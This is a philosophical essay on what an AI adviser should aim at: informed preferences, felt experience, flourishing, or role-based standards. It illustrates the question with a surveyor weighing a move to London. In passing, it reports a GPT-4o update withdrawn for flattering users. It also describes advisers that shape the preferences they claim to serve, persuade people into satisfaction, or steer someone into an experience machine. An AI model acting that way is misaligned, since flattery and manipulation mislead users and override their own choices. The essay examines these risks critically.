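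Sobel's later work suggests a reply, although he did not aim it at Velleman. He holds that the purpose of information is to give an accurate sense of what an option would be like, so some ways of presenting it can be better than others. A photograph of the worst morning of the year, however vivid, gives the surveyor a false picture of her commute, and a month of commuting gives her a more accurate one than either the photograph or the number. This standard rules out many presentations but still leaves more than one. An accurate account of London could dwell on the trains or on the bridges she would work on, and she might choose differently after each without having believed anything false.

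The objection therefore succeeds in part. It makes sense to speak of what the surveyor would want if informed only where every accurate presentation would lead her to the same choice. A perfect forecast of her feelings would reduce the problem but not remove it, because she might still give the dull ones more weight after a gloomy presentation. This is a problem for an AI adviser that aims at what she would want after hearing the facts, because it also decides how she hears them and can to some degree produce the preference it then claims to serve. It would have to try several fair presentations and check whether her answer stays the same.

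### When the choice changes the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change what a person knows and also who they are. Her best-known example is having a first child, and her most vivid is becoming a vampire, when all one's friends who have done it say that it is marvellous and that a mere human could not possibly understand. The argument goes:

1. To choose rationally between two futures by how one would find them, a person must be able to judge beforehand what each would be like.
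2. Some experiences teach people something that they could not have learned without having them.
3. Some of the same experiences also change people's deepest preferences, so that a person cannot tell in advance what they will come to care about.
4. So people cannot make such choices rationally in that way.

The second premise repeats Sobel's point about descriptions, and the natural reply is to ask people who have had the experience. If nearly everyone who resembles the surveyor is glad to have had a child, she has evidence that she would be glad too, even though she cannot imagine it. Paul objects that she cannot learn from evidence about other people what the experience will be like for her. That is true, but a person may not need to imagine a feeling to act on a prediction about it. A patient can sensibly accept an anaesthetic whose effects she cannot imagine. Insofar as the difficulty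 is one of prediction, data about enough people could reduce it.

Better prediction doesn't settle which preferences should count when a choice would change them. Suppose an adviser knows for certain that the surveyor, who now cares most about her work, would care much less about it as a mother and be delighted with her life. Should the adviser go by what she values today, which her life as a mother would serve badly, or by what she would value then? Her being glad afterwards can't settle it, because recruits to a cult are often glad afterwards too. But if today's values always take priority, no one should ever do anything that would broaden their tastes.

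*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that desire-based theories become incoherent when preferences depend on the life a person leads. For example, if the surveyor would prefer the London life once she was in London, and the Aberdeen life if she stayed, then each life is better than the other by the preferences she would have while leading it. The article concludes that how a person would have felt about a life they never lead is irrelevant to how good that life is for them, and that what counts is how they feel about it while leading it. It also recommends giving up the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better. This is a reasonable way to remove the contradiction, but it replaces informed preference as a ranking of lives with something closer to lived experience.

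Paul suggests, more modestly, that since people cannot know such outcomes beforehand, they can choose according to whether they want to find out who they would become. An adviser can offer the surveyor the choice in those terms, but it then leaves the decision to her current curiosity and gives up the claim to know what her informed self would say. Perfect forecasts would remove half of Paul's argument but leave intact the stronger half, which is about whose preferences count.

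### Several equally ideal selves

Changing preferences are one reason a person may have many fully informed selves who disagree. Sobel noted in 1994 that the surveyor's outlook at thirty differs from her outlook at sixty, and that informing her at each age would produce two advisors. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that a person can have multiple such advisors even at a single moment.

Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, stimulation, good relationships and, very strongly, to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She could also satisfy them as an eco-terrorist, if she would find that fulfilling. Information removes some options, such as a life of athletic fame that she would find shallow and exhausting. It also adds some, just as a person who learns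 about kiwi fruit for the first time acquires a reason to eat one. But the conservationist and the terrorist that Greenie could become would both know all the facts, and each would be appalled by the other. Horne argues that a person's actual desires can develop into a coherent whole in several ways, and that neither full information nor anything else in those desires singles out one of them.

Horne argues that similarity to the actual person may not identify one true ideal self, because several candidates may be equally close to her, depending on whether one counts the number of desires kept, their strength or how long she has had them. Similarity also has no obvious merit, since the actual person's mistakes were the reason for consulting an ideal self.

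In an article on whether these objections threaten coherent extrapolated volition, Muehlhauser and Williamson proposed a way to combine the views of a person's different extrapolated versions. They adapted Nick Bostrom's suggestion that someone unsure which moral theory is true might imagine the theories sending delegates to a parliament. A system would simulate several versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and give some of them seats in a parliament, where they would vote and trade votes. No member has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia. Muehlhauser and Williamson offered this as a way for a machine to find out roughly what is good for someone, and did not claim that the vote makes it good.

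They also listed its weaknesses. No member can compare their own life with all the others, so members may misjudge what they are voting on. If most of the possible lives would drive a person mad, allotting seats at random would make most members mad. Members may still look down on the ordinary person's life. Simulations detailed enough to be accurate might also have moral claims of their own.

The parliament also needs a voting rule, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose nine of Greenie's ideal selves have seats and vote on three careers:

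| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Investor | Scientist | Conservationist |
| 3 | Conservationist | Scientist | Investor |
| 2 | Scientist | Conservationist | Investor |

If the career with the most first choices wins, Greenie becomes an investor, with four votes against three and two. Yet investor would lose a head-to-head vote against either scientist or conservationist by five to four. Horne considers the Borda count instead, which with three options gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. Scientist then wins with eleven points to eight for each of the others, even though all nine selves are fully informed and none has changed her mind.

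Nothing in Greenie's desires determines which voting rule to use or who gets the seats. If the parliament is meant to define what is good for her, it therefore only moves the arbitrary choice into the parliament's design. It works better as a procedure, particularly if most sensible rules agree or the leading options are all good. Horne is fairly confident that some voting method could overcome the technical problems. His deeper worry is that Greenie might have no motive to obey a committee whose members backed the winner for incompatible reasons, which repeats Rosati's objection about authority.

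Horne prefers to let the actual person choose among her possible ideal selves. On this view, Greenie should follow the advice of the one she would choose to become if she could see them all.

Horne argues that letting an ill-informed person decide doesn't defeat the purpose of consulting better-informed ones, because every candidate is already fully informed and so the person cannot pick a bad one. She can still miswant, because she has to guess how she would like being each of these people, and the eco-terrorist's life may look more thrilling from outside than it is. But her mistake would be limited to options that some informed version of her endorses. Perfect forecasting would not reduce the disagreement among the selves, because none of them has a false belief about how anything will feel.

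### If desires make things good, why correct them?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges the whole practice of improving people's desires before consulting them. He compares it to checking a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery, because the time is what it is whatever the watch shows. If the time depended on the watch, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to fix it. His argument is this:

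1. Correcting a desire makes sense if the desire is supposed to detect something that is good independently of it.
2. On a full-information account, desires do not detect what is good. They make it good.
3. So the account has no reason of its own to correct them, and must either accept people's actual desires or admit that some things are good whatever anyone wants.

Philosophers began correcting actual desires because accepting them as they are gives absurd results. Enoch thinks that correcting them merely to get better results is ad hoc. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel says that many defenders of the account, including Brandt and Railton, have done so.

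Sobel's main reply is that there is something to get right, namely what the option would be like, and that this is not a fact about what is good. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines and not the one she would have. Sobel compares informing her to running a careful taste test, in which people start equally hungry, clean their palates between flavours and taste the flavours in varying order. The people running the test can take these precautions without any idea which flavour ought to win.

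Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's point seems right for the correction that miswanting calls for. It justifies replacing the surveyor's imagined London with the real one, even if nothing is good apart from people's wanting it. It does not justify making her kinder, more consistent or more like the person she wishes she were, as some clauses of coherent extrapolated volition would, so those changes need separate reasons. Dorsey similarly argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. Enoch's challenge does not depend on how well people forecast. If everyone forecast perfectly, there would be no false pictures to correct, and the challenge would apply only to the other improvements.

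Some philosophers accept his challenge and do without idealization. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes the simplest form of the theory, which says that getting what we want is good in itself for us. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends that form and denies that a desire should count for less just because a false belief caused it. Such a theory can handle many mistakes by distinguishing what people want for itself from what they want as a means. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol. He wants a gin, and drinking the petrol won't get him one. If the surveyor wants London only to stop feeling flat, London will not give her what she wants, and an adviser can tell her so without consulting an ideal self.

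This covers many cases of miswanting, and in them it has the same implications as informed preference. The two differ when she wants London for its own sake and would be disappointed by it. On the simple theory, getting there is still good for her to some extent, though the disappointment may frustrate enough of her other desires to outweigh that good. But it is hard to believe that getting there is good for her at all if her desire came entirely from a false picture of the city.

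Eden Lin's *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019) offers a version that avoids this result. On Lin's view, whether a thing is good for a person depends on their attitude towards it in the circumstances in which they actually get it. Sobel had pointed out that someone with no desire for pineapple might love it on tasting it, and had taken this as a reason to look to informed desires. Lin can say that eating pineapple is good for that person because they like it when they eat it. This doesn't require imagining an ideal self who has tasted everything, so Sobel's and Rosati's puzzles about such a self don't apply. Of all the replies, Lin's concedes the least.

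It does change what an adviser has to work out. To help the surveyor, the adviser would estimate how much she would favour her life in London while living there, and her life in Aberdeen if she stayed, rather than what she would choose tonight with better information. Those are still predictions about her future attitudes, and the adviser could get them wrong just as she could. They are also much closer to predictions of how the two lives would feel.

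## The case for aiming at how people's lives feel

If an adviser has to predict how the surveyor would feel in London and in Aberdeen, it might as well aim at those feelings. It loses nothing by doing so if, as Gilbert and Wilson proposed, the surveyor's desire for London is only a prediction that she will like it there. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) made a similar argument about how economists appraise projects. Economists usually go by what people would choose or say they would pay for, but people underestimate how far they will get used to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they happen to be thinking about. Kahneman and Sugden suggested that measuring how people feel might avoid the odd preferences these errors produce.

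The surveyor has not lived in London yet, so someone still has to forecast how life there would feel. An adviser can check forecasts of this kind by asking people who moved from Aberdeen to London how they feel on a Tuesday evening and comparing their answers with what it predicted. It can't check forecasts of what a fully informed surveyor would want in the same way, because there are no fully informed people to ask.

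Hedonism, the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasant than unpleasant experience, would give this target a foundation in ethics. A designer who isn't a hedonist could still aim at experience when little else is at stake, such as in the choice between two equally safe anaesthetics. A move to London is a harder case, because the surveyor also cares about her father and about large buildings.

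### Choosing and feeling

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two things that economists have called utility. Decision utility is the weight that an outcome carries in someone's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. In the paper's example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets each shock, so the next morning he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. A system that learned from his choices would infer that he does not mind the shocks.

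An adviser that aimed at the man's informed preference would protect him too, since he would avoid the faulty toaster if he knew about it. But the example shows how direct the evidence of feeling can be, because the adviser only has to notice the gasp and doesn't have to work out what the man would choose if he could remember.

Economists had largely given up on experienced utility because they believed that nobody could measure it and that rational people's choices revealed all they needed to know about it. Kahneman and colleagues rejected both beliefs. They compared pleasure with felt temperature. Felt temperature is just as private, but people report it in orderly and similar ways. Both scales also have a natural zero, a neutral point that people recognise as "neither hot nor cold" or "neither pleasant nor unpleasant".

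Once there is a zero, one can add moments up. Suppose the surveyor rates her feelings through an ordinary working day from −5 to +5, and the adviser multiplies each rating by the number of hours it lasts:

| Part of the day | Aberdeen | London |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.5 hours at 0 = 0 | 2 hours at −2 = −4 |
| Work | 8 hours at +1 = 8 | 8 hours at +2 = 16 |
| Friends | 3 hours at +3 = 9 | 1 hour at +4 = 4 |
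| Home | 4.5 hours at +1 = 4.5 | 5 hours at +1 = 5 |
| Total | 21.5 | 21 |

Her total is slightly higher in Aberdeen. In London her work is better, but the trains and the absence of her friends lower her total by slightly more than the work raises it. If she rates her feelings continuously, the sum becomes an integral, U = ∫u(t)dt, where u(t) is how she feels at time t. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) made adding intuitive with the example of a course of painful daily injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two injections accepts that pain can be added across moments.

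Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin proved that a rule of this kind follows from three conditions:

- adding a neutral stretch of time leaves the total unchanged;
- making any moment feel better never lowers the total;
- replacing one stretch with a better one always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

These conditions allow the adviser to convert ratings into values before adding them, as long as a higher rating never gets a lower value and neutral stays at zero. Adding the raw ratings, as the table does, also requires assuming that a one-point improvement for an hour is worth the same anywhere on the scale. That assumption can decide the result. If an hour at +4 is worth three times an hour at +2, rather than twice, London's total rises to 23 and it wins. The adviser cannot tell from the surveyor's ratings alone which conversion is right.

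The conditions also imply that order doesn't matter. A year that starts badly and ends well has the same total as that year in reverse, if the ratings include any hope, dread or disappointment that the order causes. Many people would rather have the year that improves, but a system that added up moments would give that preference no weight of its own.

### How people remember an experience

The easiest way to find out how something felt is to ask afterwards, but people can then rank experiences differently from how the moments add up. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. Those last 30 seconds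 were still unpleasant, though less so for most students. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. In a repeat without continuous ratings of discomfort, 24 of 37 participants also chose the longer trial.

The choice depended on how the longer trial ended. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Most students could say which trial had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge when choosing. After comparing the two trials, one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

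According to the peak-end rule, people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and largely neglect its duration. In an experiment with pleasant and horrible short films, Fredrickson and Kahneman found that making a film nearly three times as long barely changed how people rated it afterwards. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect that persisted across the conditions they examined. Back and colleagues (2025) compared people's momentary reports with their later judgements and found that the effects of peaks and endings varied with how general or specific the later question was.

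If the surveyor remembered whole days in this way, she would prefer London. Its best moment (+4) and its last (+1) average 2.5, against 2 for Aberdeen. Applying the rule to a working day is a stretch, because the early experiments used short episodes that were pleasant or unpleasant throughout, and a working day is a mix of both. But the example shows how she could sincerely say that London was better despite having felt slightly worse there.

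Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the effect on 682 hospital patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what came before. These patients later rated the whole procedure at 4.4 out of 10 for discomfort, compared with 4.9 for the others, and 8 per cent ranked it worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, compared with 14 per cent of the others. Over about five years, 53 per cent returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others. Chance could easily explain this gap, which became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reasons for the examination and its findings.

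The hospital trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain to less. The extended procedure took only about a minute longer on average and its average pain was slightly lower, so total pain (average pain multiplied by length) was nearly the same in both groups. The trial does show that a gentler ending makes patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant. Their later ratings tracked their average pain fairly closely but had little to do with how long the procedure took.

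Kahneman and his co-authors called the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. They doubted that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would turn it down for another half-minute in the water. They also mention experiments in which people compared descriptions of a long and a short trial, and nearly all preferred the short one. People therefore rarely make the mistake when they see the relevant facts together. The cold-water result is good evidence against inferring what people want from what they choose to repeat, but not against relying on informed preference, which in this case agrees with the sum of how people felt from moment to moment.

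Aiming at how lives feel and aiming at informed preferences conflict more often where memory has a value of its own. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asked whether a doctor should prolong a patient's pain if the gentler ending would make the patient judge the whole episode less bad. Someone who adds up how each moment feels can say yes if the better memory spares the patient enough dread, or brings them back for a test that prevents a painful disease, because those later moments also count. If the memory has no such effects, prolonging the pain only makes the total worse. A patient who understood all this might still ask for the better memory, and an adviser that aimed at informed preferences would have to respect that.

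### What a system would measure

Researchers measure feelings as they happen through experience sampling, in which a beeper or phone prompts people at intervals to report what they are doing and how they feel. This largely avoids the biases of memory, but it interrupts people all day. The day reconstruction method, which Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues introduced in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), is less intrusive. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's description of the method lists four positive and eight negative items, each rated from 0 to 6. Reports from 909 employed women closely matched the results of earlier experience sampling studies. To get a single figure for an episode, a designer would still have to decide how much worry cancels out how much enjoyment.

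Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going. Surveys usually ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. According to Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, this takes half a minute or less, while reconstructing a day takes about 40 minutes. The difference makes it very tempting to treat the life satisfaction question as a quick measure of happiness.

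A life satisfaction question measures something other than mood. Plant discusses an artist who is poor, often rejected and miserable, and who would be happier as an accountant but still judges a life of painting to be better. A beeper that prompted the artist to report their mood would record misery, while the artist might answer the satisfaction question with an eight. Better measurement would not remove this difference, because both reports are accurate. A designer who wants one number has to decide whether the artist's mood or judgment counts for more, and that is a decision about what is good for people.

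Plant argues that life satisfaction is really a kind of desire satisfaction, because people judge how their life is going by comparing it with how they want it to go, and Plant sees no other way they could do it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called these wants global desires, meaning desires about one's life as a whole rather than particular parts of it. If this is right, a system that maximised life satisfaction would still be relying on preferences, namely people's current preferences about their lives, as they report them after living with the results. That has one clear advantage over asking the surveyor on the night of the offer, because a year later she at least knows what London is like.

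People's judgements of their lives can also change when nothing else does. Plant points out that if these judgements determine how well people's lives go, anyone can have an excellent life by deciding that it is excellent. Most people probably could not make themselves believe this at will, but a persuasive AI system might convince them.

Some technology companies already train systems on people's reports of satisfaction. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube said in 2021 that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trains a model to predict the ratings other viewers would give. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. But a viewer may give five stars to a video that keeps her up until two in the morning and makes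 the next day miserable. To train on experienced utility, a company would need to sample how its users feel through the day, including when they are not using the product, and compare their reports with those of similar people who use it less. It would also have to stop the system from learning to influence the reports.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine tests whether a company that had solved all these measurement problems would be measuring the right thing. In this thought experiment, scientists can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. Once inside, she forgets that none of it is real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life. If experience were all that mattered to how well their lives went, they would seem to have every reason to accept. *The Experience Machine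 and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) examines the thought experiment in detail.

Hawkins doubts that a refusal proves much. When Hawkins wrote, nobody had rigorously tested how most people would answer Nozick's question. Those who refuse may not really believe the machine would work, or they may have a status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever situation they are already in. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine they had been living in such a machine all along, and many chose to stay. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, adds that people may refuse because they fear power failures and sadistic operators. Sumner thinks a world without such risks would be too unlike ours for us to learn much from our choices in it.

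People may also refuse to enter the machine for reasons unconnected with their own good. Hawkins would refuse because she would never know what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know even if knowing were bad for her. A hedonist can accept this, because hedonism is a theory about what is good for people, and people sometimes care more about other things than about their own good.

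This reply protects hedonism as a theory of well-being, but it makes felt experience a worse alignment target. An adviser acts on someone's behalf, so it should act on Hawkins's wish to know about her family, whether or not fulfilling it benefits her. A system that aimed only at how her life felt would have a reason to put her in the tank, and a reason to heed her refusal only if it spoiled the experience. Kahneman and colleagues saw a milder form of this danger. They thought that choices like the students' weaken the claim that people should decide for themselves because they know what is good for them, but that the value of freedom and the risk of abuse of coercive power are sounder reasons for letting people decide.

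More ordinary illusions avoid most of the worries about Nozick's machine. Sumner thinks it would be puritanical to say that an evening in a convincing virtual world must be worse for a person than an evening in the real one. But people who discover that their friends' affection was an act are usually hurt and angry, and Sumner takes this to show that they wanted the affection and not just the appearance of it. A hedonist might answer that the discovery is what hurts. An example in Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006) makes that answer less convincing. Jackie is delighted with her marriage and does not know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and tells a friend afterwards that the woman's life is pitiable, even though the woman suspects nothing and so has not been hurt by finding out.

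Campbell concludes that hedonism best explains one part of well-being, how a life goes "from the inside". It seems right for an AI adviser, too, to treat feelings as one part of well-being. Suppose a system knew of the affair and was sure that Jackie would never hear of it otherwise. It would keep quiet if it aimed at her feelings. If it aimed at her informed preference, it would at least have to consider whether she would want to be told, and her reaction to the film suggests that she would.

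### Getting used to bad conditions

People can also seem badly off even when they are content with things as they really are. Amartya Sen objected to measuring well-being by happiness or desire because people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. Imagine a tenant who has lived in a damp flat for ten years and whose landlord bullies him. He has stopped expecting repairs, and he says in a survey that he is happy.

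The tenant may be wrong about how he feels. Riis and colleagues, who studied how patients adapt to illness, explained why an overall report of happiness might be too high. A patient can spend long periods in a moderately low mood yet remember mainly the brief times when things were normal and pleasant. If the tenant is like this, a hedonist adviser would be right to distrust the survey and sample his moods through the week instead. This is an advantage of aiming at how his life feels over aiming at life satisfaction or asking him whether he would like to move.

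If the man in the damp flat really feels well most of the time, the hedonist can make two replies. First, feeling well is worth a lot, and outsiders who assume he must be wretched may be making the same error as healthy people who imagine paraplegics are always miserable. Second, the adviser should compare his life with the other lives open to him. Even a contented man may feel better in a dry flat with a polite landlord, and if so the hedonist will recommend the move.

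Both replies are good, but neither covers the case in which he would feel no better after moving. An adviser that counted only feelings would be indifferent between repairing the flat and leaving it alone, and would prefer a meditation course if that raised his mood a little more. Most people would think he has a claim to a dry flat anyway. Informed preference handles this imperfectly, since a man who has learned to expect little may still want little after he hears the facts. But it would at least count his preference for the repairs if he has one.

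### Producing pleasure directly

Some of the strongest arguments for hedonism are objections to the view that satisfying any desire makes your life better. In an example of Parfit's that Plant retells, someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and supplies as many doses as you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. On that view, the addiction would be excellent for you. A hedonist can say that it does you no good, which is surely right.

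The drug becomes a problem if it feels wonderful. An AI system that maximised pleasant feeling would choose the injections over friendship, work and a better flat if the drug were strong enough. It would not need to deceive anybody, as the experience machine does, because the person could enjoy the pleasure while knowing exactly where it came from.

Sumner offers hedonists a partial way out by distinguishing pleasure from enjoyment. Pleasure is a bodily sensation, like that of a hot bath, and people can be indifferent to it or even dislike it. Enjoyment is a response to a whole situation, in light of what a person cares about. Pain and suffering differ in the same way. After his first marathon, Sumner would have felt cheated without the ache in his legs, because it reminded him of what he had done. On this view, enjoyment is what makes lives go well, so a device that only produced pleasant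 sensations would not be enough. But a better device could also stimulate enjoyment, along with the sense that everything one cares about is going splendidly, so the experience machine is still a problem for hedonists.

To exclude the machine, a theory has to count something outside the mind. Pallies describes Fred Feldman's version of hedonism, in which only pleasure is good for people, but pleasure in something true is better for them than pleasure in something false. Jackie's delight in her marriage would then count for less than she thinks. In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) goes further, arguing that the things people are disposed to take pleasure in are themselves good for them. One of his examples is a novice violinist who would be thrilled to have the whole room listening. If the room is listening, that is good for her, even if she is too absorbed in playing to notice and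 never finds out. Sumner would disagree, because he thinks nothing can make a life better without directly or indirectly affecting the experience of the person living it.

In a later book, which Plant discusses, Sumner proposed that satisfaction with one's life counts as well-being only if it is authentic, meaning that the person was not manipulated into it and that it would survive better information. This rules out Jackie's satisfaction, which would end if she knew about her husband, and it may rule out the tenant's, if his landlord taught him to expect nothing. But to apply the test, an adviser has to work out how Jackie would feel about her life if she knew the facts. That is very close to working out her informed preference, and it gives up the main practical attraction of aiming at feelings, which was that the adviser could just ask people how they felt.

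## The case for other targets: flourishing, shared standards and the person's own say

If the tenant in the damp flat is content, an adviser that aims at his feelings or his informed preferences may have no reason to press for repairs. Some writers would say a dry home is good for him whatever he feels or wants. Others would say an adviser should do what its job requires, just as a housing officer should report the damp without first asking how the tenant feels. Still others would make sure he knows he can have the repairs, then let him decide.

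### Flourishing, and who defines it

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train AI systems to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm. By flourishing they mean a life that goes well in several ways, including health, satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. They compare AI safety today with twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers learned to diagnose illness and then found that they could not use their measures to determine what a good life is. A model can likewise refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or waste their time.

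Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of the good life into four families: those based on happiness, those based on desire, objective list theories, which count things such as friendship and knowledge whether or not a person wants them, and perfectionist theories, which count the exercise of virtues and abilities. They don't choose among the four, because the four tend to support one another. Someone who becomes braver may achieve more, and enjoy it. But the surveyor's choice is hard because the things on the list conflict. London offers her better work and money for her father's care, but it takes her away from her friends. A system can explain that trade-off to her, which is roughly what the paper recommends. However, a developer who wants to train a system to increase flourishing needs a score, which has to specify how many evenings with friends are worth giving up to build a bridge.

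Researchers at Google make a narrower case. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that current training relies on what users like in the moment. They set the immediate value of AI against its possible long-term cost in four areas of well-being:

| Area | What people get at once | What long use may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work, a partner for brainstorming | Weaker critical thinking, memory and professional skill |
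| Relationships | Company, advice, practice for difficult conversations | Less patience with other people, withdrawal |
| Feelings | Comfort at any hour | Emotional dependence, less tolerance of conflict |
| Identity and agency | Freedom to explore who one is without embarrassment | Less trust in one's own judgement, loss of purpose at work |

Ratings mostly record the middle column. Denton and colleagues mention a year-long study of cancer specialists, who worked faster with AI at first but gradually lost expertise. They need that expertise to check the AI's output.

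Optimising over a longer period is not enough by itself. Companies that recommend videos and posts found that clicks were a poor guide to what people valued, and many of them switched to measures of "long-term value". Denton and colleagues point out that this usually meant whether people kept coming back. But people keep coming back to many things they wish they could give up. The paper asks developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, by which values, and who ends up worse off, instead of proposing a single better measure.

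Miswanting supports part of this argument, because if people misjudge how they will feel in a year, a developer should not grade advice by how they feel tonight. But hedonists and defenders of informed preference can agree with that. If a specialist is losing her skill and would be dismayed to learn of it, an adviser that aims at informed preferences has a reason to protect the skill. If her work has become duller, an adviser that aims at feelings has a reason too. Flourishing adds a separate reason only if the loss is bad for her even though she would not mind it and feels no worse. That may be so, but evidence that people mispredict their feelings cannot show it, because that evidence is only about feelings.

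Laukkonen and colleagues write that people "routinely misjudge what will make them better off". They conclude only that a system should admit uncertainty, show the trade-offs and invite reflection. That seems right, since people who define flourishing are no less likely to misjudge it.

A company could write the definition, but an ideal of the good life that one company can add and then demote within a year is an unreliable guide for a person's life. In December 2025 OpenAI added directives such as "love humanity" to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues counted this as a move towards positive alignment. Ten months later OpenAI revised the document again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that loving humanity no longer has its own section, and objects to OpenAI treating it as a matter of style.

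The public could also help decide the principles a model follows. The Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, recruited a thousand demographically representative people to draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI has collected views from more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec where they disagreed with it, though it rejected some of their proposals as too risky. These exercises make a company's general rules more legitimate, but they help the surveyor less, because strangers cannot tell her how much her four friends should count.

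Laukkonen and colleagues would mostly leave it to the user. They define flourishing as something that has to be "user-authored". One person may choose a system that simply follows instructions, and another may authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals. They call this consented guidance, as opposed to imposition by experts. It is the most attractive of the answers, but users can still miswant when they define their own flourishing. If the surveyor wrongly believes that a bigger career will make her happy, she will include one in her definition, and the system may then pursue it more persistently than she would have done alone. To prevent that, the system would have to work out what definition she would write if she knew better, which is again her informed preference, now about her life as a whole.

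### Standards for the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a more basic doubt about whether the preferences exist to be found. People often construct a preference only when they have to choose, using reasons and values that may have no common measure. The surveyor may never have weighed her friends against her father's care, and she would still have to do so even with a perfect forecast of how each life would feel. Her preferences also change over time and vary between settings, so it is unclear which of them an assistant should match.

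The paper proposes instead that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards of that task, and a general assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on the standards, which could differ between systems.

Some human professions already work this way. A financial adviser in Britain has to check that an investment suits the client's circumstances and objectives, but doesn't need to know whether money will make the client happy. A career adviser, human or artificial, might have a duty to reveal that a recruiter is paying for referrals, point out an awkward clause in the contract, and ask about dependants. The surveyor's adviser could do all of this on the night of the offer, even if nobody could predict her mood.

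That is an advantage where forecasts are poor. But the negotiators would still have to decide whether the standards require the adviser to tell her that the lift in mood will probably fade, and how hard it should press the point if she dismisses it. To decide this, they would have to judge what does clients good, and they would rely on their own forecasts to do so.

Miswanting supports this view only slightly, by adding to the appeal of a target that needs few forecasts. The main arguments do not depend on it, because preferences would be incomplete, changeable and in conflict with other people's even if everyone predicted their own feelings perfectly.

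Kazeev and Phan also reject preference matching, but they distrust negotiation as a replacement because people with harmful values may write those values into the agreement. They cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that faithfully represented its users would have to accommodate that belief. Kazeev and Phan would keep it out of AI, along with the preference for agreeable falsehoods and the wish for help with a bribe.

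They propose a fixed minimum standard instead of a negotiated one. The system's objective is competence, which means tracking reality well enough to solve the user's actual problem. It may not trade away factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for better results. Beyond this minimum, it should adapt to people's values wherever no external test favours one side, as in the choice between a life built around family and one built around work.

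The floor is less complete than their examples suggest. Hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so lawfulness does not exclude it there. Accuracy about how it harms children comes closer to excluding it, but somebody still has to decide that the harm matters more than the parent's wish.

Few of these cases involve miswanting. A parent who hits a child may be badly wrong about the child without misjudging their own feelings. A user who enjoys flattery gets the feeling she hoped for. Kazeev and Phan also discuss people who scroll through videos until late at night and feel worse for it, but many of those people know how they will feel in the morning. Kazeev and Phan's case for withholding some preferences rests mainly on false beliefs about the world, weak self-control and harm to others.

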